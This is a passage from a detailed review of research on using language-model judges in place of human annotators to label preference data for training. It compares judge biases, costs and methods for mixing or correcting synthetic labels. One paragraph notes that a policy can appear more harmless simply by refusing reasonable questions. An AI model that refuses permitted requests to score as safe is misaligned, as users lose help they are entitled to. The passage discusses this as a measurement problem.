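Agreement rates don't separate noise from bias. Suppose 65% of people prefer the shorter of two answers and a judge picks it 10% of the time. Two randomly chosen people would agree 54.5% of the time, and a person would agree with the judge 38% of the time. A different judge that always picked the shorter answer would agree with a random person 65% of the time, more often than another person would. A developer that selects judges by agreement with individual labels may therefore favour one that represents a divided population as unanimous.

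### A test of consistency

The rule of thumb also assumes that judges are consistent. Kitch and Shah (2026) tested this assumption in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, using reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They had about 27,800 reviews from each of three sources: people, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. Each review included ratings from 1 to 4 for the paper's presentation, soundness and contribution, and an overall score from 1 to 10.

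The researchers estimated the function each group used to turn the three ratings into an overall score. They assumed only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Irreducible error is the average squared error that remains with the best such function, so a lower value means that a group combined the ratings more consistently. Misalignment is the average squared difference between a model's function and the human one.

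| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.321 | 1.139 | 1.251 |
| Misalignment with people | 0.971 | 5.157 | Not applicable |

GPT-4o fits the rule of thumb fairly well. It was much more consistent than the human reviewers, and its function typically differed from theirs by about one point on the ten-point scale. Llama doesn't fit it, because its labels were noisy as well as biased. It was nearly as inconsistent as the reviewers and differed from them by about 2.3 points.

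The human figure pools thousands of reviewers, so some of it reflects differences between their standards rather than noise in the usual sense. Reviewers who each apply their own standards consistently will still look inconsistent if those standards differ. The method also doesn't measure whether a paper deserved its ratings, so a model that gave every paper the same scores would have an irreducible error of zero. GPT-4o used a narrow range of criterion ratings, which may have made it look more consistent than it was.

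These were review scores, not preference labels, and both models are old. Kitch and Shah consider the comparison too limited for firm conclusions. Still, it shows the need to check whether each judge has low noise.

How biased human labels are depends on what a developer wants them to measure. Labels from a random sample of a population are, by definition, an unbiased measure of what that population prefers. But if the developer wants to measure accuracy, a tendency to miss errors in confident prose is a bias, and most people in the sample may share it. Averaging their labels then reduces the noise but not the shared bias, as it does with labels from a judge model.

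### Features that judges and people value differently

Most research on LLM judges starts from a suspected bias and tests for it. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) tried to find differences without choosing them in advance. They combined 27,734 pairs of responses from Community Alignment, PRISM and LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous models. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, then asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose a response from each pair.

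The researchers converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represented each difference using a few of 32 features. GPT-5.1 proposed a description of each feature from the five pairs in which it was strongest, and a smaller model tested the description on 100 other pairs. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed this test.

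The judges agreed with people about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other, though on quite different pairs. The disagreements were not random:

| Feature of a response | How judges and people differed |
|---|---|
| Fulfils a harmful or inappropriate request instead of refusing | GPT-5.1 and Claude valued it about 6 points less than people did |
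| Emphasises concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty | All three judges favoured it, while people disfavoured it |
| Frames a situation as growth and challenge instead of emotion and empathy | Everyone disfavoured it, but people did so less, by at least 7 points |

The points are changes in a response's predicted chance of winning, with length and the other features held constant. They don't measure whether the judges or the people are right. A developer that wants its model to refuse harmful requests may prefer the judges' labels to people's on those pairs. The feature descriptions also come from a model and could miss what the judges and people were reacting to.

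In a second test, GPT-5.1 judged 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments about academic life and legal problems. It chose longer and more formal academic advice than Reddit users did. On legal questions, it favoured advice to clarify the facts and follow formal procedures, while users were more receptive to suggestions of lawsuits and surveillance cameras. Agreement between the model and users was only about 30%.

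The human labels in that test are only a proxy, because they come from votes on comments. But this alone wouldn't explain 30% agreement, since random votes would match the judge half the time. Either GPT-5.1's judgments are largely the opposite of Reddit users' preferences, or something reversed the labels during processing. A reversal is only a suspicion, but it needs to be ruled out before anyone relies on the Reddit results, because it would also reverse the direction of every reported difference.

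### Length can count either way

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the gap between judges and people directly. They assume that every response, or pair of responses, has an underlying human score *Z*<sub>H</sub>, and that the judge's score is

*Z*<sub>J</sub> = β*Z*<sub>H</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *X* measures a feature such as length, and its γ is how much more weight that feature has in the judge's labels than in people's. A negative γ means that the feature has less weight in the judge's labels, though that weight may still be positive. The β here is a scaling factor unrelated to the KL penalty.

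The model was applied to six judges and two datasets: 2,780 responses that people had rated against detailed rubrics, and 5,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. On both datasets, all six judges gave less credit for length than people did. On the Arena data, judges also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging responses, and more for bold text.

This differs from the usual complaint that LLM judges favour long answers, which is about how much they reward length at all. γ compares judges with people, who may reward length even more. Reducing how much a judge rewards length could therefore move its labels further from human preferences. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that some differences may come from human biases, so making a judge match people more closely isn't always an improvement.

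The gaps were not statistically significant on technical questions, although that test had fewer pairs. The six judges also had similar biases, which the researchers attribute to similar training. If that is right, a vote among several judges will remove less bias than a developer might hope. The researchers did not vary the features experimentally, so the results describe associations. A language model produced some of the feature scores.

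### Citations that the judge can't open

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of length in scientific answers changes with the dataset. The study compared people with four open-weight judges on 12,249 pairs from SciArena, labeled by 102 researchers, and 169 pairs from ResearchQA, labeled by 31 annotators with PhDs. People had access to the cited sources, but the judges did not.

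No single correction for length would suit both SciArena and ResearchQA. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer responses, while people showed no reliable preference. On ResearchQA, people favoured longer responses more than any judge did. A one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference raised a response's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points with people, compared with 5.9 to 11.2 points with Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

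The table shows how one standard deviation more of each citation feature changed a response's chance of winning on SciArena, in percentage points.

| Who chose | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The judges agreed with the researchers that varied sources are good, but gave variety about three to four times as much weight. The judges differed much more from one another on the number of citations. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge, was furthest from the researchers on citations. A developer labelling scientific answers would get a noticeably different reward model from each judge.

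On ResearchQA, people also penalised answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list, by about 10 points. The judges did not penalise this as strongly. To see what the judges responded to, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one response in each pair and left the text unchanged. Shuffling the words in titles or giving false publication years made all four judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that response. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that links led to the wrong papers, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges.

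A reader who clicked the links would notice the swapped addresses at once. The judges could not check the links and appear to have responded to whether a reference looked right. Giving them the cited documents might remove much of this difference. However, the main comparison is correlational, and 169 pairs is a small sample, so the ResearchQA figures are less certain than those from SciArena.

### Stories that divided readers

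People and judges can also differ in how divided they are. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories from models without that training. Each of the 60 pairs of stories matched GPT-5 with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven English or psychology undergraduates read every pair and chose the story they preferred.

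Readers chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time and barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.070 across the study's six questions. An LLM judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%). It chose DeepSeek-R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, whereas readers chose R1 42.9% of the time.

These percentages aren't quite comparable, because one counts individual votes and the other counts pairs. Taking the majority of seven votes usually moves the percentage further from 50%. But if each vote had independently had a 55.2% chance of favouring the reasoning model, the majority would have favoured it in only about 61% of pairs.

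The judge was a combination of models that had done well on an older set of 97 stories with human ratings. It scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average won. DeepSeek-R1 led by an average of only 0.21 points, but it led consistently, so labels that recorded only the winner almost always favoured it. Soft labels based on the size of the lead would have been less extreme, but they would still have favoured R1 even though most readers didn't.

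Shorter sentences correlated with higher scores from the judge, which may explain part of its preference for GPT-5. Sentence length doesn't explain its preference for DeepSeek-R1, because the DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length.

The study presents the readers' disagreement as real differences in taste. Most readers' overall choices closely followed one quality, which varied from reader to reader. But they answered all the questions about a pair together, so an early impression could have influenced every answer. No reader judged the same pair twice, so the study can't show how stable these tastes were. Whether or not the differences are real, a reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to treat one kind of story as clearly better, on pairs where seven readers as a group did not clearly favor either kind.

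### Preference for related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. A high win rate for those responses isn't enough to show it, because they may simply be better. A fairer measure is the difference between the judge's choices and people's on the same pairs:

*S* = *P*(judge picks its own model's response) − *P*(people pick that response).

In the data that Wedgwood and colleagues assembled, GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it picked the OpenAI response and people didn't, one response fulfilled a harmful or inappropriate request and the other didn't. Some of the 12-point gap may therefore come from differences in how GPT-5.1 and people judge refusals, rather than from which company made the model.

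A comparison with unrelated judges would help identify the cause. If Claude and Gemini also chose OpenAI's responses 12 points more often than people did, the cause would be a preference that all three judges share. If they didn't, self-preference would be a more convincing explanation.

Preference leakage is a related problem in which a judge favours models connected to it. A model may have been trained on text the judge wrote, descend from the same parent model, or come from the same company. A model trained on the judge's text picks up some of the judge's habits of phrasing and structure, and the judge then rewards them.

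The 12-point figure is arguably closer to leakage than to self-preference in the strict sense. The datasets are older than GPT-5.1, so the model was choosing between responses from other models, including earlier models from the same company. Wedgwood and colleagues don't make this distinction, and their measurement can't separate the effect of company ties from that of shared training data.

An experiment could measure how much a judge's connection to a model affects its preference labels. Researchers would train two copies of one model, the first on text from teacher A and the second on text from teacher B, then have both teachers judge the same pairs of responses from these students. If A chose its own student 60% of the time and B chose A's student only 45% of the time, the 15-point gap would measure the effect of the connections, because both teachers judged identical responses. Some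 of the gap could reflect a difference in taste that the teachers passed on to their students, but that is the kind of leakage that concerns developers.

Familiar wording may be one reason for these preferences, but it doesn't explain every strong preference a judge has. In the story study, the judge preferred the reasoning models' stories even though they had higher perplexity for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge, which means Llama was less likely to have written them itself.

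A judge model's bias towards text from related models poses the greatest risk to preference labels when only one of the two responses comes from such a model. Even if the policy generated both, the judge could favour whichever response sounds more like a related model's output, and repeated training would then move the policy towards that style.

### Which roles a judge can fill

Coyne described three roles for human annotators: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority. Coyne wrote about people, so applying these roles to an AI judge is an inference.

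A judge model is best suited to extending its designers' judgment. The designers write down what they want, and the model applies those instructions to more pairs of responses than they could read. The right way to check the judge is to compare its choices with the designers' own on a sample of pairs. A difference from the public's preferences, such as a stronger preference for refusals, is acceptable if the designers intended it.

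The strongest argument for synthetic labels is that they follow a written principle, which anyone with access can read, criticise and propose to replace with a better one, whereas Hou and colleagues note that projects with human annotators tend to leave the criteria underspecified. A developer that revises a principle can also relabel the same pairs and see which choices changed. With human annotators, some choices might change because people were tired or because different people answered. A judge can apply the same text to every pair, while vendors in a large workforce may interpret the guidelines differently.

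A written principle doesn't fully determine the labels. Where it leaves a choice open, the label depends on the judge's own tendencies, which readers can't learn from the principle. Explicit instructions don't always override these tendencies. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence telling the judges not to favour longer answers, at least 97% of the choices stayed the same, even though some of these judges clearly favoured longer ones. Developers therefore need to inspect the labels as well as the principle.

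A judge can also provide evidence about facts. It may assess claims about drug doses or tax law more accurately than an annotator, especially if it can search for sources. But agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because judges with similar training can make the same mistakes. The judges in the citation study couldn't open the sources, so their choices were weak evidence of whether those sources supported the answer.

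Synthetic labels need more support before they can serve as evidence of what a population thinks. If a judge model gives Response A a probability of 0.65, that number describes how likely the model is to choose A, and it doesn't mean that 65% of any group of people would. A developer could compare the judge's probabilities with the choices of a representative sample and correct them to approximate the share of people who prefer each response. The corrected probabilities could match the sample overall and still be wrong for some groups, such as older people, or some subjects, such as politics, so the developer would also have to check the groups and subjects that matter to it.

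The hardest thing to justify about synthetic labels is their authority. An AI judge isn't one of the people a decision affects, and even a perfect prediction of how they would vote does not mean they have voted. People could vote on the principles and leave the judge to apply them. The labels' authority would then come from the public's decision instead of the company's, but the public would still need a way to check that the judge applied the principles as intended.

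### Simulating individual annotators

A more ambitious idea is to have a model predict each person's choices. If it worked, a developer could keep the variety of human preferences while collecting far fewer labels. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgements of conversations from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Annotators could choose A, B or neutral.

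After making their choices, the annotators watched recordings of their own work and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers then gave a language model one to eight examples of an annotator's choices, with or without these explanations and a log of the annotator's clicks, and had it predict how that annotator would judge other pairs. Across four models, the explanations helped most, while the click logs generally made predictions worse.

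The recommended version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their explanations. The table compares this version with the same model given no information about the person.

| Task | No examples | Eight examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48.2% correct | 58.1% correct |
| Helpfulness | 50.0% correct | 55.8% correct |

This was among the best of 64 combinations, and the average gains were much smaller, at 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points. Examples from the right person worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models did learn something about individuals.

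He and colleagues found that simulations of individual people did not significantly outperform a simpler method on either task. That method always predicts the answer a person gives most often, without reading the responses. When a person disagreed with the majority, the simulations were right about 36% of the time. The researchers note that a method based on the majority would get all of these pairs wrong. But choosing at random among the three options would be right a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the models can predict when and how someone will disagree.

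People who often chose neutral on helpfulness were much harder to simulate. So were people who often disagreed with others, on both tasks. This seriously limits the use of simulations to represent a population, because they would be least accurate for the people whose views a majority vote already leaves out.

The study also didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again later. A score of 58% would be fairly good if annotators repeated only 70% of their own choices, but would look poor if they repeated 95%. He and colleagues note that this comparison is missing, and warn against using the simulations to replace real evaluators.

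## What happens when synthetic labels replace or join human ones

A judge that disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs might still train an equally good policy if either response is an acceptable choice in most of those pairs. To test this, researchers train one policy on human labels and another on a judge's labels, then compare what the policies write. The result means something different if the experiment also changed the prompts and responses, or if a model rather than a person scored the outcome.

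### The same pairs with different labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, in which only the labels differed. Using OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model, and had people evaluate the results.

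| Human evaluation | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant, but the difference on harmlessness is. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they chose the judge-trained one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness.

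This is impressive because the judge had disagreed with people on about 22% of summary pairs, in a test that left out close calls, and on about 31% of helpfulness pairs. Many of these disagreements may have been near ties or annotators' mistakes, which matter less when a reward model learns from thousands of pairs. The policies may also have had different faults that balanced out. Lee and colleagues noticed that the human-trained policy sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the judge-trained one wrote more run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 summaries found no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

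The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. A policy can become more harmless by refusing more requests, and the harmless rate doesn't penalize refusals of reasonable questions. Anthropic also mostly let the crowdworkers who provided the human labels decide what "harmless" meant, so the result may depend as much on those labels as on the judge.

### A judge stronger than the examples

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned the claim that training on a judge's labels greatly improves on supervised fine-tuning. Many projects at the time fine-tuned a model on responses from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage could simply have come from switching to a stronger model. When the researchers used GPT-4 to write the fine-tuning responses too,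 supervised fine-tuning alone outperformed the existing two-stage methods.

This doesn't affect Lee and colleagues' comparison between human and synthetic labels, because both policies started from the same model. It could affect how much either policy gained over that model, since the judge was much larger than the policy. Two other runs suggest that a stronger judge isn't necessary. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, even though this judge agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of pairs. In the helpfulness experiment with direct scoring, the starting model itself was the judge, and the trained policy won 66% of comparisons.

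### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Banerjee and colleagues now put a human preference pair at $1.30 and a synthetic one at $0.0102 for helpfulness or $0.0194 for summaries. The synthetic prices include the cost of writing the prompt and both responses.

The human price comes from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 samples of attempts to provoke harmful responses. This price is a rough guess for other datasets. It is probably much too low for HelpSteer3-Preference, where at least three people judged each pair and explained their ratings in writing, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they paid only $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Banerjee and colleagues tested how their results would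 change at human prices between $1.00 and $1.60, a range that excludes both Skywork's costs and the $10 or more that Lambert gives for some comparisons.

Judging accounts for nearly all the cost of the synthetic labels. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging those that survived filtering cost $1,052.67, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. Two votes, one with the pair in each order, would have brought the cost below a tenth of a cent per pair at the same rates.

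### The same budget for each source

Banerjee and colleagues used these prices to study what a fixed budget buys. They started with three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first trained each model to reproduce the chosen responses from its dataset, then ran DPO on the same pairs. The budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000, with an additional $13,000 budget for human data.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
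|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The model gpt-oss-20b compared each trained model's responses with the chosen responses in Anthropic's helpfulness test set or OpenAI's summary test set. The evaluation used 2,048 prompts per task and two runs of every configuration.

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and the gains then levelled off. With more synthetic data, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. At up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference were barely better than the untrained models. At $13,000, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

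On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with its best synthetic dataset. Qwen could already summarise before training, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 pairs of human data. It took about 6,000 pairs to recover and reached only 53% with 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600.

The choice of human dataset also mattered. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset performed worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families, and filtering the data by subject and score didn't help. Lee and colleagues had also found that, after correcting for length, neither human nor synthetic labels gave a meaningful improvement with this dataset. The dataset's vote-based labels or forum-style responses could be the cause. Banerjee and colleagues rank Anthropic's data between this dataset and HelpSteer3-Preference,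 but their appendix lists Anthropic's data as used only for evaluation, so it is unclear how reliable that ranking is.

### What changed besides the label

The budget experiment replaced the prompts and responses as well as the labels. A version of Llama already trained as an assistant wrote the synthetic prompts and responses, and Qwen3-32B chose between the responses. A base model that copies almost 10,000 of an assistant's answers learns how an assistant writes, whatever the labels add, but it has little chance to learn this from 76 answers. At the experiment's batch size, two passes through 76 pairs amount to about ten updates, compared with more than 1,200 for the synthetic helpfulness pairs that the same $100 buys.

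Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller human datasets are too small to train on meaningfully. Their result is therefore a good guide for a team with a base model and $500. A team that already has a fine-tuned assistant and wants to know whether humans or a model should label its response pairs would need an experiment closer to Lee and colleagues'.

The table of budgets allows a rough comparison at equal size, because $13,000 of human data and $100 of synthetic data each contain about 10,000 helpfulness pairs. For two of the three models, that much human data beat every synthetic dataset, including some several times larger. So on helpfulness, much of synthetic data's advantage comes from its lower price. On summaries, the advantage doesn't depend on price, because a few thousand synthetic pairs did better than 10,000 human ones.

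The models trained on synthetic data may have done well on summaries partly because their output was shorter and cleaner. Untrained models tend to ramble, and the judge was instructed to prefer a shorter, cleaner summary to one with stray text or excessive length, even if the shorter one covered less. Models trained on human-labelled summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, and those trained on synthetic data wrote 92. The researchers take the shorter responses as a sign that length alone doesn't explain the synthetic models' success. That makes sense if the judge rewards length, but this one was told to penalise excessive length.

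On helpfulness, the synthetic data also resembled the test more closely. The researchers showed the generating model a sample conversation from Anthropic's data and filtered its output to a similar length, about 180 tokens on average, whereas examples in HelpSteer3 average 1,052. Since a model scored every result, the models trained on synthetic data may again have benefited from learning another model's preferences.

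To check the scoring, two of the researchers labelled only 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the judge 72% and 76% of the time and with each other 80% of the time, each with a margin of error of about 11 to 12 points. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, so their labels are a poor standard for checking the judge. These checks also don't show whether the judge scored models trained on human and synthetic labels equally fairly. Testing that would require people to compare the two models' responses directly.

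### Pooling the labels

The simplest way to combine human and synthetic labels is to put all the labeled pairs into one dataset. Lee and colleagues tried using both kinds of feedback and found no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other training setups might do better.

Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that, for helpfulness, the remaining 1% still bought about 12,700 of them, compared with 9,900 human pairs. With 95% spent on human data, synthetic pairs outnumbered human pairs by almost seven to one. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures scored 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

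It is surprising that adding data does this much damage when the mixture keeps 99% of the human pairs. The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but the mixed model's summaries averaged only 37 tokens, while those from the models trained on a single source averaged 92 and 213. Dilution would have produced an average between those two, so something else seems to be involved. The experiment also covered only a narrow range of splits at one budget, so it provides little evidence about other cases, such as adding a few hundred human pairs to a large synthetic dataset.

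Pooling has a more basic weakness, which is that the loss treats every label as coming from the same source. Suppose 1,000 human labels favour the shorter of two sourdough answers 65% of the time, and 10,000 labels from a judge favour it 10% of the time. In the pooled data, the shorter answer wins

(650 + 1,000) / 11,000 = 15%

of the time. The human labels have hardly moved the result, and collecting more judge labels would reduce their influence further.

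### Sending selected pairs to people

A developer can instead have people label only the pairs where their judgement is most useful. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a router to select these pairs. They started with about 10,000 pairs that had both human and model labels, and built many versions of the dataset, each using human labels for different pairs and model labels for the rest. They trained reward models on a sample of these versions, then fitted another model to predict a reward model's performance based on the kinds of pairs that people had labelled. The router uses those predictions to select which pairs in a new dataset should go to people.

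This experiment changed only the labels and used benchmarks to score the results. The chosen mixtures of human and model labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. One plausible reason is that the model judge handles easy prompts well enough without help, while annotators, like the judge, struggle with the hardest ones.

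The router learned from scores on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known answers, so it favours labels that help on that test. This is a weakness because raising a reward model's RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 often brought no improvement on seven newer tests, as Liu and colleagues at Skywork found. Miranda and colleagues did find smaller gains on other benchmarks. A developer also needs some pairs with both human and synthetic labels before training a router.

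### Human labels that guide a larger automatic set

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, and tried to find out which labels to trust. They did not change the text of the pairs, and models had written the prompt, the responses or both in more than 99% of them.

The researchers started with pairs that people had carefully labelled. A reward model trained on model-labelled pairs then predicted the human choices. For each pair it got wrong, the researchers fetched up to eight similar unchecked pairs. For each pair it got right with probability *p*, they fetched 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is one pair at 0.9 and four at 0.6. Several language models then labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. The researchers repeated this for eight rounds.

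They then trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the remaining tens of millions. A pair could keep its original label if this model and either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds agreed with it. About 26 million pairs remained after the whole process. In a check on random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its decisions to reverse a label.

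Human involvement seemed to matter a great deal. In tests on the first round, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models checked the labels and by 2.3 when people did. Including human-labelled examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points. Over eight rounds, a version without human guidance levelled off at about 74 to 75, while the full process reached 83.

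But the people in this project had a lot of help from models. Another test compared three ways of working:

| What annotators had | Change from a starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on what mattered in that pair | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, leading language models and the full instructions | +3.2 |

Each group contained different pairs, and the researchers had found that this alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided annotators is therefore too small to distinguish from no gain. Annotators who could look things up and ask a model to run code produced much better data. NVIDIA banned chatbots to keep its labels human, whereas Skywork let annotators consult them as long as the annotators made the final decision.

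The judges' quality may also explain part of the gap. When the researchers had all the project's language models judge the benchmarks directly as a group, they averaged 86.0, about the same as the main 8-billion-parameter reward model's 85.8. The group did better on questions with correct answers and worse on most of the others. It included stronger models, some with web search, that were added only near the end. A fully automatic process built on these might get past 75, but Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test that at scale.

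Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, many with labels assigned by a program or a model. The researchers trained policies with the finished reward models, and these beat policies trained with their older reward models. They didn't train a policy with the version that had no human guidance, so we don't know how the 8-point gap between reward models affects the answers users get.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

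Xia and colleagues use human labels to measure a judge's bias and subtract it. The idea is easiest to see with a simple percentage. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer response 70% of the time. People label 500 similar pairs, and the judge labels those too. On the 500, the judge picks the longer response 71% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time, so the judge's rate is 13 points too high. The corrected estimate for the large set is

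70% − (71% − 58%) = 57%.

The estimate uses the large set for precision and the small one to remove the bias. Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss, in a method they call debiased DPO:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>judge</sub> ℓ(*ẑ<sub>i</sub>*) − (1/*n*) Σ<sub>human</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* [ ℓ(*ẑ<sub>i</sub>*) − ℓ(*z<sub>i</sub>*) ].

Here ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair, *ẑ* is the judge's label and *z* is the human label. There are *N* pairs that need only a judge's label and *n* pairs with both. The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss on the judge's labels. The second estimates how much the loss would change if people had supplied the labels instead. On average, the terms that use the judge's labels cancel, which leaves the loss that human labels would have given.

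The weight *w* corrects for differences between the two sets of responses. A human-labelled pair counts four times if the model that wrote the large set is twice as likely to write each of the pair's two responses as the model that wrote them. When the same model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

Under this formula, the correction for a pair is zero if the judge and the person agree. If they disagree, the two losses differ by *d*, the policy's current margin in favour of the person's choice on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the correction adds −*w d*/*n* to the total. This term pushes the policy towards the person's choice with constant force, however well the policy has already learned it, whereas an ordinary label pushes less as the policy learns. With few human labels and long training, the policy could presumably overfit to these disagreements.

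### What the correction assumes

The human labels must reflect the preferences the developer wants. If annotators overlook errors in confident prose, the method will correct the judge towards overlooking them too. The human-labelled pairs must also include the same kinds of questions as the large set. If the large set contains tax questions and the human set has none, no weighting can reveal how the judge treats them. The theory also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the weights stay within reasonable limits.

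Under these assumptions, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to

√(*v*/*N*) + √(*vν*/*n*) + √*ν* · (error in the weights),

where *v* measures how flexible the policy is and *ν* is how often the judge and a human label disagree. In the middle term, *n* human labels have the same effect as *n*/*ν* labels would without a judge. If the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, 1,000 human labels do the work of 4,000.

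Disagreement among people limits this saving. If 85% of people preferred the same response in each pair, two annotators would agree about as often as OpenAI's did. Even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would then disagree with 15% of human labels, so the saving could be no more than about sevenfold. This is still valuable, but a developer could not replace a large human dataset with a few dozen labels.

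In the main experiments, models scored the results and the text stayed the same. The researchers created "AI" labels for human-labelled datasets by reversing 40% of the human labels at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In another experiment, Qwen3-30B stood in for people and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B acted as the judge. They agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with text sampled at low temperature.

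| Labels | Summaries, random errors | Dialogue, random errors | Dialogue, a weaker model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds pooled | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| All labels correct | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered about 90% of the loss from random errors and about 60% of the loss from a weaker model's errors. The second figure is more relevant to practice because a real judge may consistently favour the wrong response. Random reversals make every preference look weaker without changing which response wins. For example, if 90% of people prefer A, 58% of the labels will still favour A after 40% of them have been reversed at random.

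Pooling is an easy baseline to beat when 40% of the judge's labels are wrong. The researchers didn't report an important comparison, a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels. If that policy had done as well as the corrected one, the judge's labels would have contributed nothing.

Xia and colleagues also propose a version that doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model and instead directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference model's. Errors in the judge's probabilities and in the weights then affect the final bound mainly through their product, so a 10% error in each has an effect of only about 1%. This version should be more reliable in theory, but on summaries with random label errors it did slightly worse than an existing method without any correction until the researchers gave the human labels extra weight.

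### Why the results on mixing differ

Pooling human and synthetic labels failed in two independent experiments, while combining them more selectively succeeded in three. The results differ partly because the studies compared their mixtures with different baselines.

| Study | Role of the human labels | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Pooled with the judge's labels | Human labels alone | No gain |
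| Banerjee and colleagues | Pooled with synthetic pairs | The better single source | Usually worse |
| Miranda and colleagues | Replace the judge on selected pairs | Each source alone | Better |
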